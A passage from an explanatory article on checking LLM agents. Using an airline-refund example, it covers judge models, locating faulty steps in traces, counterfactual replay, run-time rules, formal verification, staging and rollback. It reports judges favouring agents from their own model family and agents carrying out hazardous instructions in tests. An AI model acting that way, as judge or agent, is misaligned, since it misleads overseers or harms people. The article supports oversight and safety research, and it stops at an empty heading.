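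Some of the changed labels were probably corrections. Annotators changed 34 of their outcome judgements, 31 from success to failure. One annotator had accepted an agent's choice of the cheapest used Porsche until the verifier's output identified a cheaper one in the same search results. But people may also defer to a confident explanation, and the study cannot separate the two effects. The in-house results have a different weakness, because the developers refined the verifier using labels from the in-house set.

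The choice of judge can greatly change a published success rate. On the WebVoyager benchmark, the small agent Fara-7B had a success rate of 74.6 percent according to the benchmark's own judge and 37.9 percent according to the Universal Verifier. For GPT-5, the figures were 90.6 and 71.0 percent.

### Rare faults and false alarms

Suppose an agent handles 1,000 refunds and 5 percent of the runs, or 50, are faulty. A judge catches 80 percent of the faulty runs and wrongly flags 10 percent of the good ones. It flags 40 faulty runs and 95 good ones, so only 40 of its 135 flags, or about 30 percent, are correct. It passes the other 865 runs, of which 10, or about 1.2 percent, are faulty.

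Recall is the share of faulty runs that the judge flags, and precision is the share of its flags that are right. Let $\pi$ be the share of runs that are faulty, $r$ the recall and $f$ the share of good runs that the judge flags. Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f} \qquad\qquad \text{faulty share of passed runs} = \frac{\pi(1-r)}{\pi(1-r) + (1-\pi)(1-f)}$$

With the same judge, both results depend heavily on how common faults are:

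| Faulty runs | Flags that are right | Faulty share of passed runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7% | 0.2% |
| 5% | 30% | 1.2% |
| 20% | 67% | 5.3% |
| 40% | 84% | 12.9% |

As an agent improves, a larger share of the judge's flags are false alarms, and reviewers may start to dismiss them. Overall accuracy is a poor way to compare judges when few runs are faulty. If 5 percent of runs are faulty, the judge classifies 89.5 percent of runs correctly, but a judge that passed every run would classify 95 percent correctly.

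Real judges can raise many more false alarms than this one. Bodhwani and colleagues' counts imply that their supervisor judge caught about 80 percent of failures but also rejected about 47 percent of successful runs. If 5 percent of runs were faulty, only about 8 percent of its flags would be right. At the same fault rate, a judge with the Universal Verifier's in-house error rates would be right in about 14 percent of its flags, though only about one in 1,300 of the runs it passed would be faulty. Even on Rahman and colleagues' Traverse test, where about half of the software runs had failed, two in five of GPT-5.5's flags were wrong.

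These calculations assume that a judge's error rates stay the same when the mix of runs changes, which may not be true. In the sample of 150 conversations, 57 percent of runs had failed, and 48 percent of the 63 runs that the supervisor judge accepted were failures. The higher failure rate alone would have raised that share from 20 to about 33 percent. Chance may explain some of the remaining difference because the judge accepted so few runs, but the failures may also have been harder to recognise.

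A judge's precision is easier to measure than its recall, because people need to review only what it flagged. Pisupati and colleagues had data scientists review 1,131 flags that judges raised on single steps of customer-service and data-analysis runs. When the open model gpt-oss-120b reasoned at length, 58 percent of its flags had the right location and a sound explanation, 26 percent had only the right location, and 16 percent were wrong. When it reasoned briefly, 41 percent were wrong. The reviewers did not look for errors the judges missed, so the study does not measure recall.

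To estimate recall, the airline would have to recheck some of the refunds its judge passed. If 1.2 percent of the passed refunds are faulty, a random sample of 100 would contain no faulty ones about 31 percent of the time, so finding none in a sample of that size would be weak evidence of high recall.

### Leniency towards a judge's own kind

A judge may also favour agents built on models from its own family. Bodhwani and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 score the same runs on a seven-point scale. GPT-5.5 generally gave lower scores, and the gap was 0.75 points wider for agents built on Claude than for others. The ranking of agents hardly changed, but a difference of that size could lift an agent over a pass mark. The comparison can't show which judge was biased, since GPT-5.5 could have been too harsh on Claude agents.

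Other tests in 2026 had mixed results. *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026) reports that in simulated complaint handling, each of four judges favoured its own model family most. This preference was strongest for Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-32B, and much smaller for GPT-5. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) reports a similar preference among judges that read images, though GPT-4o showed relatively little. But Pisupati and colleagues found no significant preference in their judges, and *CAREBench* (2026), which tests how models respond to risks to children, found no strong pattern among frontier judges.

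Part of the disagreement may come from how researchers measure the bias. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that a model that always gives better answers than a weak rival is right to prefer its own every time. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) describes research that separates bias from quality by using tasks with verifiable answers. The airline could do the same with past refunds whose correct amounts it knows. If a Claude judge passes more of the wrong refunds when a Claude agent made them than when another company's agent made the same mistakes, the judge is being lenient toward the Claude agent.

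## Finding the step that went wrong

If a judge decides that a refund was wrong, the airline knows which case to reopen. To learn what to change in the agent, somebody has to find the step at fault. Several research groups have tested whether language models can do this, but the scores are hard to compare because the groups define the step at fault differently.

### Three definitions that pick out different steps

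Rahman and colleagues look for the first mistake, the earliest step that was wrong given the evidence the agent had at the time. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) look for the decisive step, the earliest one that would have turned failure into success if corrected. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) look for the earliest step after which every possible continuation fails.

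Suppose the airline's agent handles the couple's cancellation, for which the right refund is 370 dollars, like this:

1. It looks up the booking, which shows two passengers, a fare of 240 dollars each and a 40-dollar bag charge.
2. It writes a note that there is one passenger.
3. It opens the booking again to check the bag charge, sees the second passenger and corrects the note.
4. It subtracts the 75-dollar fee once instead of twice and gets 445 dollars.
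5. It tells the customer the amount and gets a yes.
6. It pays 445 dollars, which the airline cannot take back.
7. It confirms the refund.

The first mistake is the note in step 2. Correcting it earlier would not have prevented the failure, because the agent corrected it and then still got the fee wrong. The decisive step is the calculation in step 4. Failure became inevitable only with the payment in step 6, since the agent could have recalculated the fee until then. An engineer studying how the agent misreads bookings needs to find step 2, while one repairing the fee calculation needs step 4. Any check meant to stop the payment has to run before step 6.

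The published definitions distinguish the first mistake from the decisive step less clearly. Zhang and colleagues specify that after the correction, later actions "are adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". If every later action is correct, correcting step 2 also makes the run succeed, because the agent will get the fee right in step 4. The earliest decisive step would then always be the first mistake. The two can differ only if the agent keeps making its usual errors after the correction.

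Chen and colleagues' definition has the opposite problem. An agent answering a question could in principle recover at any moment before it submits its answer, so failure would usually become inevitable only at the very end. But in two of the three systems they studied, the annotators placed most failures early in the run, so the annotators probably asked whether recovery was likely, not whether it was possible. They also considered the agents' roles. If a second agent had the job of checking refunds and approved 445 dollars, they would blame the approval and not the calculation.

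*Who Broke the System?* (Xia, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a real run in which the definitions seem to give different answers. A team of agents had to estimate the earnings from collecting bottles, using prices from Wikipedia. One agent repeatedly failed to find a price, and a second agent then used an assumed one, which Xia and colleagues consider the decisive step. The second agent later said the team should recheck Wikipedia, so the run was still recoverable, but it ended before anyone did so.

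In more than half of the failed runs that Wang and colleagues traced, the error began at a different step from the one people had marked as decisive.

### Three ways to search a trace

Zhang and colleagues released the first widely used test of this skill, Who&When. It contains 184 failed runs in which several agents worked together on questions that mostly require web research. In 126 runs, a program called CaptainAgent assembled a new team for each question. The other 58 came from Magentic-One, a hand-designed team of five agents. Three experts marked the responsible agent and the decisive step in each run, which took 84 hours in total, or about 27 minutes per run. They were unsure about 15 to 30 percent of their labels before discussing them.

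The researchers then had GPT-4o search the traces in three ways:

- **Whole trace at once.** The model reads everything and names an agent and a step.
- **Step by step.** The model sees one more step at a time and stops at the first one it considers a mistake.
- **Binary search.** The model decides which half of the trace contains the mistake, then which half of that half, until one step remains.

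These are the results when the model did not know the right answer to the question, with the assembled teams first and Magentic-One second:

| Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Whole trace at once | 51% / 53% | 14% / 4% |
| Step by step | 26% / 33% | 15% / 9% |
| Binary search | 30% / 36% | 17% / 7% |
| Random guess | 29% / 12% | 19% / 4% |

Reading the whole trace was the best method for naming the agent at fault, because the model could compare what all the agents had done. It was the worst for naming the step, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of finding one detail in a long text. On the assembled teams, all three methods named the right step less often than a random guess would. The step-by-step method and binary search did better than chance on these teams only when the model was also given the right answer to the task.

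Both narrower searches depend on a series of correct judgements. If a model checking steps in order wrongly flags 5 percent of the correct ones, it will stop before reaching a mistake at step 20 about 62 percent of the time. A binary search through 128 steps takes seven decisions, and if each is right 80 percent of the time, all seven will be right in about 21 percent of searches. On the longest runs, of 93 to 130 steps, all three methods scored close to zero.

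Combining two methods raised step accuracy on the Magentic-One runs to 12 percent. The model first read the whole trace to name an agent as the source of the error, then went through only that agent's steps. This used almost nine times as many tokens as reading the whole trace once.

These scores are from 2024 models. Reasoning models did not solve the problem at the time either. OpenAI's o1 found the faulty step in 14 percent of the Magentic-One runs, and DeepSeek R1 mostly did worse than GPT-4o.

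Zhang and colleagues suggest using the results in aggregate, since all three methods correctly identified the agent that failed most often across the Magentic-One runs. But that was the web-browsing agent, and Xia and colleagues found that judges often wrongly blame agents that browse the web or check results, because earlier mistakes first become visible in those agents' work. A judge with this bias would rank the web-browsing agent first even if many of the individual verdicts were wrong.

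### Labels that blame the wrong component

The Magentic-One labels have a more basic problem. The content-filter crashes that Wang and colleagues discovered happened in these runs, and in 21 of the 58 runs the annotators blamed some other agent for the failure. The annotation format may have encouraged this by requiring them to name one agent without offering the harness as an option.

If those 21 labels are wrong, a judge that diagnosed every run correctly would score at most 64 percent on this part of the test. To score higher, a judge would have to repeat the annotators' mistakes. Training a model on the labels would teach it to look for a faulty agent in runs that a filter had stopped.

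Who&When also records the agents' output but not the full input to each model call. Chen and colleagues estimate that this makes a reliable diagnosis impossible in at least 21 percent of the runs. If a refund agent writes "one passenger", someone who sees only that output can't tell whether the agent misread the right booking or received the wrong one from another agent.

### Six frontier judges on Traverse

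Newer models still have trouble locating mistakes. Rahman and colleagues tested six on Traverse, the labelled set of single-agent runs they released in 2026. It contains 600 software runs, 721 computer-use runs (tasks done in a terminal) and 102 science runs. The paper describes these as a selection from a larger collection, but lists only 565 software runs in that collection, fewer than the 600 in the selection. Each model read a whole run and had to give the number of the first mistaken step, or state that there was none.

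The table covers only runs that contain a mistake:

| Judge | Software: exact step | Software: within 3 steps | Computer use: exact step | Computer use: within 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.8% | 45.8% | 29.9% | 53.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.9% | 48.7% | 32.3% | 53.5% |
| Qwen 3.5-397B | 19.1% | 32.4% | 22.7% | 39.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 17.9% | 31.5% | 27.7% | 46.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 12.1% | 30.7% | 32.2% | 54.2% |
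| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.2% | 17.3% | 24.6% | 41.9% |

In both fields, every judge found the exact step in fewer than a third of the runs. The best judges came within three steps about half the time, which would still help an engineer by narrowing the search from some 30 steps to seven. On the science runs, GPT-5.5 found the exact step 63 percent of the time, but there were only 38 of these runs, averaging about 12 steps each. The human annotators agreed with each other on the location much better than this (kappa 0.73), so vague labels explain only part of the judges' difficulty.

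Claude Opus 4.6 scored so low on software partly because it flagged only 31.7 percent of the faulty runs. Among the faulty runs that each judge flagged, Claude found the step that went wrong in about 23 percent, GPT-5.5 in 27 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 38 percent.

GPT-5.5 had the opposite bias. It flagged 98 percent of the computer-use runs that contained a mistake, but its precision implies that it also flagged about 80 percent of those that did not. Differences in how often mistakes occur may explain why Rahman and colleagues found that judges detect them far more reliably in computer use than in software. Their measure, F1, combines precision and recall, and reaches 88 percent in computer use and 70 percent in software. But 75 percent of the computer-use runs contain a mistake, compared with 51 percent of the software runs, so flagging every run would give an F1 of 86 percent in computer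 use and 68 percent in software. Only GPT-5.5 beat that baseline on software.

### Training a small model to find mistakes

Rahman and colleagues also trained Scout, a model with 4 billion parameters, for this task. It labels every step of a run as correct or incorrect. Its training had two stages.

In the first stage, the researchers gave Gemini 3 Flash runs with a human-checked label for each step, and the model wrote reasons for the labels. They discarded any analysis whose verdicts did not match the labels and trained Scout to imitate the rest. The training set contained 1,904 software and computer-use runs.

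In the second stage, Scout wrote four analyses of each run. A program scored them against the labels, and the training made the better ones more likely. The score depends on two quantities: $R_c$, the share of correct steps that Scout leaves alone, and $R_i$, the share of incorrect steps that it catches. The obvious choice would be their average, but about nine steps in ten are correct, and a model can earn half marks without finding anything. Consider a run of 30 steps, three of them wrong:

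| What the model does | $R_c$ | $R_i$ | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls every step correct | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Calls every step incorrect | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Catches one mistake, flags nine correct steps | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| Catches two mistakes, flags three correct steps | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.59 |

With the average, a clumsy first attempt at finding mistakes earns no more than not trying. With the product, it earns more, and the model can improve from there. The product has a weakness of its own, because if all four analyses miss every mistake, they all score zero and the model learns nothing. The full reward for a run with mistakes is therefore

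$$r = 0.7\,R_c R_i + 0.3\,v$$

where $v$ is 1 if the model correctly concludes that the run contains a mistake and 0 otherwise. An analysis that flags only the wrong steps still earns 0.3. In a run without mistakes, the first term is 0.7 if the model labels every step correct and 0 if it flags any.

Rahman and colleagues report that Scout then located the first mistake in a run more accurately than frontier judges did, both on 258 runs kept out of its training and on the science runs, which came from a field its training did not cover.

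Scout also chose among several attempts at the same task. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which has 89 tasks, the attempts it chose solved 90.2 percent, compared with 84.3 percent for those Gemini 3.1 Pro chose and 81.8 percent for a single attempt by Claude Opus 4.6. Scout's lead over Gemini was about five tasks. On the 500 software tasks of SWE-bench Verified, Scout reached 78.0 percent and Gemini 3 Flash 77.4 percent, a difference of three tasks. On the science tasks of BixBench, success rose from 50.1 to 53.2 percent.

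Scout chooses an attempt by estimating only how likely the whole run is to be correct, so these gains do not depend on finding the faulty step. The method requires attempts to have no lasting effect until one is chosen, so the airline could use it to calculate a refund but not to pay it.

### Labelling every step

A judge that recognises bad steps may still fail to identify the first one. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) measured both abilities on 1,000 runs totalling 8,509 steps, including customer-service runs from τ²-bench. People labelled each step +1 if it was correct and useful, 0 if it was reasonable but achieved little, and −1 if it was wrong or harmful. The 0 label covers exploration, such as opening a plausible web page that turns out not to exist.

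A step that relies on an earlier mistake also gets −1. In the refund run above, the wrong note in step 2 would get −1 and the correction in step 3 would get +1. The fee calculation and every step after it would get −1, because the quote, the payment and the confirmation all use the wrong amount.

The best judge, Gemini 3 Flash with thinking on, labelled 81.6 percent of steps correctly but identified the first error in only 65.8 percent of runs. A judge that detects the wrong final refund can label the last three steps correctly even if it misses the misread passenger count. The 65.8 percent is not comparable with the Traverse scores because it also includes runs without errors, which a judge gets right by flagging nothing, and because the runs are much shorter, averaging about 8.5 steps.

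Judges tended to call steps correct when they were not, and had the most trouble with neutral steps. Whether a search was useful often becomes clear only later, when the agent does or doesn't use the results.

The share of correct steps is also a misleading way to compare agents. The small model Qwen3-4B solved the fewest tasks but had a relatively high share of correct steps, because it often gave up on hard tasks before making many mistakes.

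The annotators could see labels from three language models while they worked, and two of these models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.2, were also among the judges tested. To check whether seeing these labels had influenced the annotators, Fan and colleagues had a separate group label 100 runs without them. This group agreed with the original labels on 84 percent of steps, while the original annotators had agreed with each other on 89 percent. The researchers conclude that the models' labels introduced little bias, though the lower agreement could reflect some.

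### Better records and a panel of judges

To find out how much the missing inputs matter, Chen and colleagues collected 220 failed runs from three systems and saved everything each model call had received, along with the agents' configuration and the code. They gave GPT-4o tools for moving around in the trace and told it the right answer to the task. GPT-4o named the right agent in 66 percent of runs and the right step in 30 percent. Without the inputs and the configuration, it named the right agent in 54 percent and the right step in 17 percent. The extra information therefore helped proportionally more with finding the step than with finding the agent. Logging the inputs costs an airline little beyond storage.

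Reading the whole trace at once identified both the agent and the step more accurately than going step by step, the reverse of the result on Who&When. Chen and colleagues suspect that the traces were longer and overloaded the model as the steps accumulated. The best search method therefore seems to depend on the length and content of the trace.

In Magentic-One, the judge found 8 percent of the mistakes made in the first third of the run, 19 percent of those in the middle third and 52 percent of those in the last third. This fits Xia and colleagues' observation that judges blame the step where an error becomes visible. Early planning errors may cause no trouble until much later.

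Xia and colleagues tried to make judges more accurate with a method called AgentLocate. A judge first names the agent and the step it thinks went wrong. Three evaluators, built on the same model but given different prompts, then see this verdict and examine the run again. Each gives its own answer, with a confidence between 0 and 1. The system adds up the confidence behind each answer and picks the one with the highest total. It then trains the judge on the evaluators' answers and reasons.

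With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, AgentLocate's trained judge named the right step in 38 percent of the test runs from the assembled teams in Who&When, compared with 19 percent for the best earlier method on the same model. But all the scores in this test are multiples of 1/42, which suggests the test had only 42 runs. The trained judge would then have been right on 16 runs and the earlier method on 8, and AgentLocate's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 25 to 53 percent.

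Surprisingly, the judge trained on the evaluators' opinions did better than one trained on the human labels. Xia and colleagues think the evaluators' written reasons taught the judge more than a bare label could. That is possible, but the evaluators run on the same model as the judge and see its verdict before giving theirs, so they probably share some of its errors. A larger test is needed to confirm that the evaluators' opinions are better training material than human experts' labels.

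### Re-running from a changed step

These judges all read a trace and guess what would have happened if one step had been different. Researchers can test such a guess with counterfactual replay, in which they restore the run to that step, change the action and let the agent continue.

A single successful replay proves little, because an agent's behaviour varies between runs. The original action therefore needs replays too. Suppose the airline restores its refund run at steps 2 and 4, and lets the agent continue 20 times with the original action and 20 times with a corrected one:

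| Restored at | Right refunds with the original action | Right refunds with the corrected action |
|---|---|---|
| Step 2 (passenger count) | 18 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Step 4 (fee) | 2 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

The agent succeeds in 90 percent of reruns whether or not the note in step 2 is corrected, because it usually corrects a wrong note itself and rarely miscalculates the fee. The improvement therefore came from giving it another chance to calculate the fee in step 4. Correcting the fee raises the success rate from 10 to 95 percent, which is evidence that the calculation decided the outcome. Someone reading the trace might suspect this but could not measure the effect.

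Replays cannot prove that failure was inevitable. If 20 replays from a given step all fail, the true chance of success could still be as high as about 14 percent. The airline knows that the payment in step 6 was final because it cannot take the money back, which is stronger evidence than any number of replays.

Replaying a task with one step changed also can't show that the original step was a mistake. If the database lists the wrong fare, replacing the agent's calculation with the right amount would fix the outcome, even though the agent calculated correctly from the fare listed. To find the first mistake, someone still has to read the information the agent had at the time.

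Chen and colleagues tested a limited form of replay. A model proposed up to three suspect steps and described what should have happened at each. The researchers re-ran the system up to a suspect step, changed the input so that the agent would avoid the suspected error, and checked whether the next three steps went as described. This raised step accuracy from 30 to 33 percent (about six more of the 220 runs) when the model was given the right answer, and from 26 to 28 percent (about three more runs) when it wasn't.

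They stopped the replays after three steps because, in their experience, even a correct intervention often failed to save a long run when the system's design was at fault. The replays therefore test whether a suspect step caused the trouble immediately after it, but not whether it decided the run's outcome. Some of these runs may have had no decisive step, like the failures Rahman and colleagues describe as building up gradually.

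Replay also requires a restorable environment. To replay a refund, the airline would need a copy of its database from before the run and a simulated customer, who might answer differently from the real one. Xia and colleagues object that changing one step also changes the later prompts, tool results and exchanges between agents, so repeated replays may point to different causes.

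## Checking an action before it takes effect

Tracing a wrong refund to its faulty step can prevent the next one, but the airline has already paid out the 445 dollars. To keep the money, it has to check the payment before it goes out. It can do this because the model only generates a request to pay, which the harness then carries out.

### One refund call and a rule

Suppose the agent has misread the couple's booking and generates a call to refund 205 dollars instead of 370. The harness intercepts the call and passes it to a short program:

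```
before refund(booking, amount):
    b = look up the booking in the database
    if b.user_id is not the verified customer:                 refuse
    if b is basic economy and b.age > 24 hours:                refuse
    if amount is not b.passengers * (b.price - 75) + b.bags:   refuse
    if amount > 1000:                                          ask a clerk
    otherwise:                                                 allow
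```

The database lists two passengers, so the program calculates 370 dollars and refuses the call. The harness returns the refusal to the model as an error message, and the agent can look up the booking again and correct the amount. A correct refund of 1,320 dollars for a family of eight would go to a clerk. The program protects the airline only if every payment passes through it. If the agent can also issue vouchers through a tool that the program doesn't cover, those vouchers go unchecked.

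A refund can satisfy all these rules and still be wrong. Suppose only one of the two travellers wants to cancel, but the agent cancels the whole booking and requests 370 dollars. The customer is verified, the ticket is eligible and the amount is right for the booking, so the program allows the call and the other traveller loses their seat. The program can't detect the error because the database doesn't record what the customer asked for.

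The program also omits the airline's requirement for an explicit yes, which is hard to express in code. *PROBE* (2026) describes a simulated flight-booking service with 20 policies. Its designers could write 16 of them as exact checks on tool calls, replies and the database. The other four required interpreting meaning, including whether the customer had explicitly confirmed a change.

A language model can write the exact rules. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) reports that a model turned the airline policy in the customer-service test τ²-bench into 16 rules for refusing calls. The rules were right on 32 of 33 hand-written test cases.

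### What run-time rules catch and what they cost

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) introduces a small language for such rules. Each rule has a triggering event, conditions to check and a response. In one example, the harness pauses a money transfer and asks the user to confirm it if the recipient is not a verified family member. A rule can also stop the run, carry out a prepared action or prompt the model to re-examine its plan.

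In one test, a simulated household robot received hazardous instructions, such as pouring water onto a laptop. Without rules, it carried out up to 79 percent of the hazardous tasks in a category. Adding rules reduced this to zero in all ten categories, but the robot's success rate on safe tasks fell from 58.6 to 54.3 percent. Checking the rules' conditions took one to three milliseconds in runs that lasted 10 to 25 seconds.

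For an agent that writes and runs code, the paper claims that the rules caught over 90 percent of risky programs. By its own counts, the rules flagged 333 of 422 programs, or 79 percent. The rate exceeds 90 percent only if the count excludes two categories in which the agent turned out not to have written the risky code. The researchers then judged 58 of the 333 flagged programs harmless and let them run, so about one flag in six was a false alarm.

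These catch rates apply to known hazards, because the researchers wrote the rules from the test sets' descriptions of the risks. The tests also began with hazardous instructions, whereas the refund agent receives a reasonable request and makes a mistake.

Rules written by OpenAI's o1 model caught about 71 percent of the robot hazards. In the rules for code, the model sometimes treated only the files named in its examples as sensitive. For the robot, it turned a vague instruction about pouring liquids safely into a ban on all pouring, which would stop the robot from watering a plant.

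### What a formal proof covers

The program that checks refunds may itself contain a mistake. Testing tries some inputs, while formal verification proves that a program has a stated property for every possible input. Engineers write such a claim as

$$\{P\}\; C\; \{Q\}$$

If condition $P$ holds before program $C$ runs, condition $Q$ holds afterwards. For the refund check, $P$ could require at least one passenger and no negative prices. $Q$ could be that whenever the program allows a call, the amount matches the refund formula. If the programmer deducts the fee once per booking instead of once per person, the proof fails, and the verifier can report a counterexample with two passengers. The airline learns about the mistake before it overpays anyone.

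*VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) automates this process. A language model turns a written policy into a checking program and a set of formal constraints. The system resolves ambiguities with the user where possible and runs tests. Nagini, a Python verifier, then tries to prove that the program satisfies the constraints. If the proof fails, the model revises its work, up to a fixed number of attempts. When the agent later proposes an action, a language model reads the agent's text and fills in the program's arguments.

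The proof shows only that the program satisfies the constraints. If the constraints and the program both deduct the fee once per booking, the proof succeeds and every couple receives 75 dollars too much. If the constraints leave out the rule on basic economy, the program can leave it out too. If the model that fills in the arguments copies "one passenger" from the agent's note, the verified program calculates 205 dollars and allows the payment. The airline's own program avoids this last error by reading the passenger count from the database, but no proof about the program can establish that the database is correct. Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee depends on a person confirming that the constraints match the intended policy.

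The results fit this limit. In a test of rules about which actions particular users may take on websites, VeriGuard with GPT-4o blocked 99 percent of the forbidden actions, but about one in eleven of the actions it blocked should have been allowed. Where the proof had succeeded, any mistakes must have come from the constraints or the arguments. In a test of access to hospital records, the same system made no mistakes.

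What happens after a refusal also affects how many tasks agents complete. Miculicich and colleagues compared several ways of handling violations while attackers tried to mislead the agents. Agents completed no tasks when any violation ended the whole task. They completed 45 percent when the harness stopped only the offending tool call and returned no result, and 63 percent when it also told the agent which rule the call had broken. These rates under attack don't apply to ordinary errors, but explaining a refusal should also help a refund agent, which can correct an amount more easily if it is told that the amount was the problem.

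A solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical formulas, can also look for conflicts within a policy. *MANTRA* (2026) uses the solver Z3 to compare generated policy checks with a formal model of the tools, and to find sequences of calls that are consistent with one but not the other. Such a search could reveal that a refund rule requires a step no tool can perform, but not that a rule is missing from both the checks and the model.

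### Verifying the plan as well as each call

A rule on single calls can block an action, but it can't make the agent do something afterwards, such as reopening a file to confirm that it saved correctly. *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) therefore also checks the agent's plan before the first call. The model writes the plan in a restricted language that shows every branch, and the verifier Dafny examines every path through it. One rule requires the agent to check whether any flight in a booking has already been flown before cancelling the booking. A plan that skips this check fails verification. During the run, a monitor blocks calls that would break a rule, and the harness shows the agent the plan's remaining steps.

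On the 50 airline tasks of τ²-bench, they compared Soteria with the bare agent and with AgentSpec:

| Model and method | Tasks completed | Completed without a violation | Cost per task (US dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini, policy in the prompt only | 48% | 34% | 0.031 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, AgentSpec | 60% | 50% | 0.032 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Soteria | 60% | 60% | 0.125 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, policy in the prompt only | 64% | 52% | 0.318 |
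| Claude Opus 4.6, AgentSpec | 62% | 56% | 0.344 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Soteria | 88% | 88% | 0.796 |

Soteria had no violations with any model because its monitor refuses every call that would break a rule. But six of Opus's 50 tasks and 20 of GPT-5.4-mini's failed without a violation. The rules also took human work. For each set of tasks, He and colleagues spent a few hours producing formulas, including 24 for the airline, and they corrected some rules and added others while auditing the results. The violation counts therefore depend on how well the final rules express the policy.

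Most of the improvement appeared when the researchers added the monitor. With an unverified plan, GPT-5.4-mini completed 44 percent of the airline tasks without a violation. Verifying the plan raised this to 46 percent, adding ready-made plans for standard procedures raised it to 50, and adding the monitor raised it to 60. For Gemini 3 Flash, the figures were 32, 32, 38 and 62 percent. He and colleagues did not test the same monitor without a plan, so their results don't show how much the plan helps an agent recover from a refusal.

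Strict rules can also reduce the number of finished tasks. On 43 longer tasks with files and documents, Opus completed 13 without any safeguard and eight with Soteria. Only five of the 13 were free of violations, so an organisation that needs every rule followed would still get three more usable results with Soteria.

### Holding a change before committing it

Staging means preparing a change without making it final. In the refund case, the harness could queue the cancellation and the payment, check them together, and release both or neither. Look-ups don't need to wait because they change nothing.

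*Trajectory-Level Speculation with Semantic Verification for Tool-Using Agents* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses this difference to save computation. A small model works through a task, and the harness runs its look-ups immediately but holds the first action that would change something. A much larger model then reviews the steps so far, keeps those before the first bad one, and replaces the bad one. On τ²-bench's airline tasks, the small model alone succeeded in 80 percent of runs and the large one in 86 percent. Together they also reached 86 percent, in about 41 percent of the time the large model took alone.

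The reviewer helped less on long business workflows, where the two models together closed only 44 percent of the gap between their individual scores. These scores measure finished tasks, not the share of harmful actions that the review stopped. When the larger model replaces an action, the new action takes effect without a second review.

A staged change can become wrong while it waits. Suppose the check approves 370 dollars, and a colleague at the airport refunds the bag charge before the payment leaves the queue. The approved amount is now 40 dollars too high. Wang and colleagues, who traced the origins of 95 failed runs, recommend tying each approval to the version of the record the check examined. If the record has changed, the harness must repeat the check. The approval should also cover the exact arguments of the call, so the agent can't get approval for one amount and send another.

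Some actions can't wait in a queue until the end of the task. For example, a customer has to receive a quote before agreeing to it, so a wrong quote reaches the customer even if the payment is never made.

### Why undoing a run often fails

Rollback restores a saved state from before the error and lets the agent continue from there. This works for a file on the agent's own machine, but it can't retrieve money from a customer's bank or an email from someone's inbox. If an airline's agent pays a customer by mistake and the airline restores its whole database to the moment before the payment, it also erases its record of the payment, and the agent may pay again. The airline can try to recover the money by charging the customer's card, but that charge may fail.

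Repeating a request is risky even without a rollback. If the payment service executes a refund but its confirmation gets lost, the agent can't tell whether the customer has the money. Ordinary software handles this with an idempotency key, a unique label sent with the request. A service that receives the same label twice executes the request only once. But an agent writes the request again from scratch, and may add a different note or split 370 dollars into 330 for the fares and 40 for the bag. If the key is calculated from the request's wording, the new key won't match the original.

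Wang and colleagues cite a test in which simple retries after a lost confirmation duplicated the effect in 53 percent of trials. In another test they cite, attaching a key to every change reduced duplicates from 28 to 4 percent. The airline's harness could build the key from the booking reference and the type of action, so that the key doesn't depend on the model's wording.

Restoring an earlier state also restores the plan the agent had then. If the agent decided at the start to waive the fee because the customer was ill, it will issue the same wrong refund when returned to the moment before payment. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in 35 of their 95 failed runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or a rule for stopping, and the restored run would have repeated it. In 92 of the 95 runs, the agents changed nothing in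 shared or outside systems, so rollback would probably work less well for agents that make payments.

### Which safeguards could have reached 95 failures

For each of those runs, Wang and colleagues also recorded which safeguards could have observed the error and acted on what it affected. Several safeguards could apply to the same run, and one counted as the most direct:

| Safeguard | Runs it could have reached | Runs where it was the most direct |
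|---|---|---|
| Independent judge that reads evidence the agent did not use | 70 (74%) | 11 |
| Task contract that fixes the goal, limits and required evidence at the start | 64 (67%) | 17 |
| Re-checking beliefs against the environment | 41 (43%) | 17 |
| Rule for ending stalled runs | 38 (40%) | 14 |
| Recorded source for every stored fact | 36 (38%) | 20 |
| Human review | 31 (33%) | 0 |
| Run-time rules on actions | 30 (32%) | 3 |
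| Tests | 20 (21%) | 8 |

These figures are based on Claude's judgement of what each safeguard could have reached. Claude also labelled the errors, and nobody reran the agents with the safeguards in place. The 74 percent means that a judge would have had something to find, but judges often miss errors in traces they have read in full.

Run-time rules probably rank low because most of these agents were answering research questions. A false belief then usually leads to a wrong answer, which rules on tool calls don't forbid. A refund agent changes bookings and moves money, so rules could stop more of its errors. Requiring a source for every stored fact was the most direct safeguard more often than any other, mainly because it would have rejected facts that agents had invented.

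Checks can share errors, just as votes can, so the percentages don't show how well a combination of safeguards would work. Suppose each of two checks misses 20 percent of wrong refunds. If their misses are independent, 4 percent get past both. But if both rely on the agent's note about the number of passengers, the second might miss 90 percent of the errors that the first missed, and 18 percent would get through. Giving the second check the booking record could help more than adding a third check that reads the same note. Wang and colleagues cite a study that compared rules for automatically approving payments. At the same level of safety, a rule that counted independent sources of evidence blocked 0.9 percent of correct payments, while the best rule that counted votes blocked 7.4 percent.

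### Approval by a person

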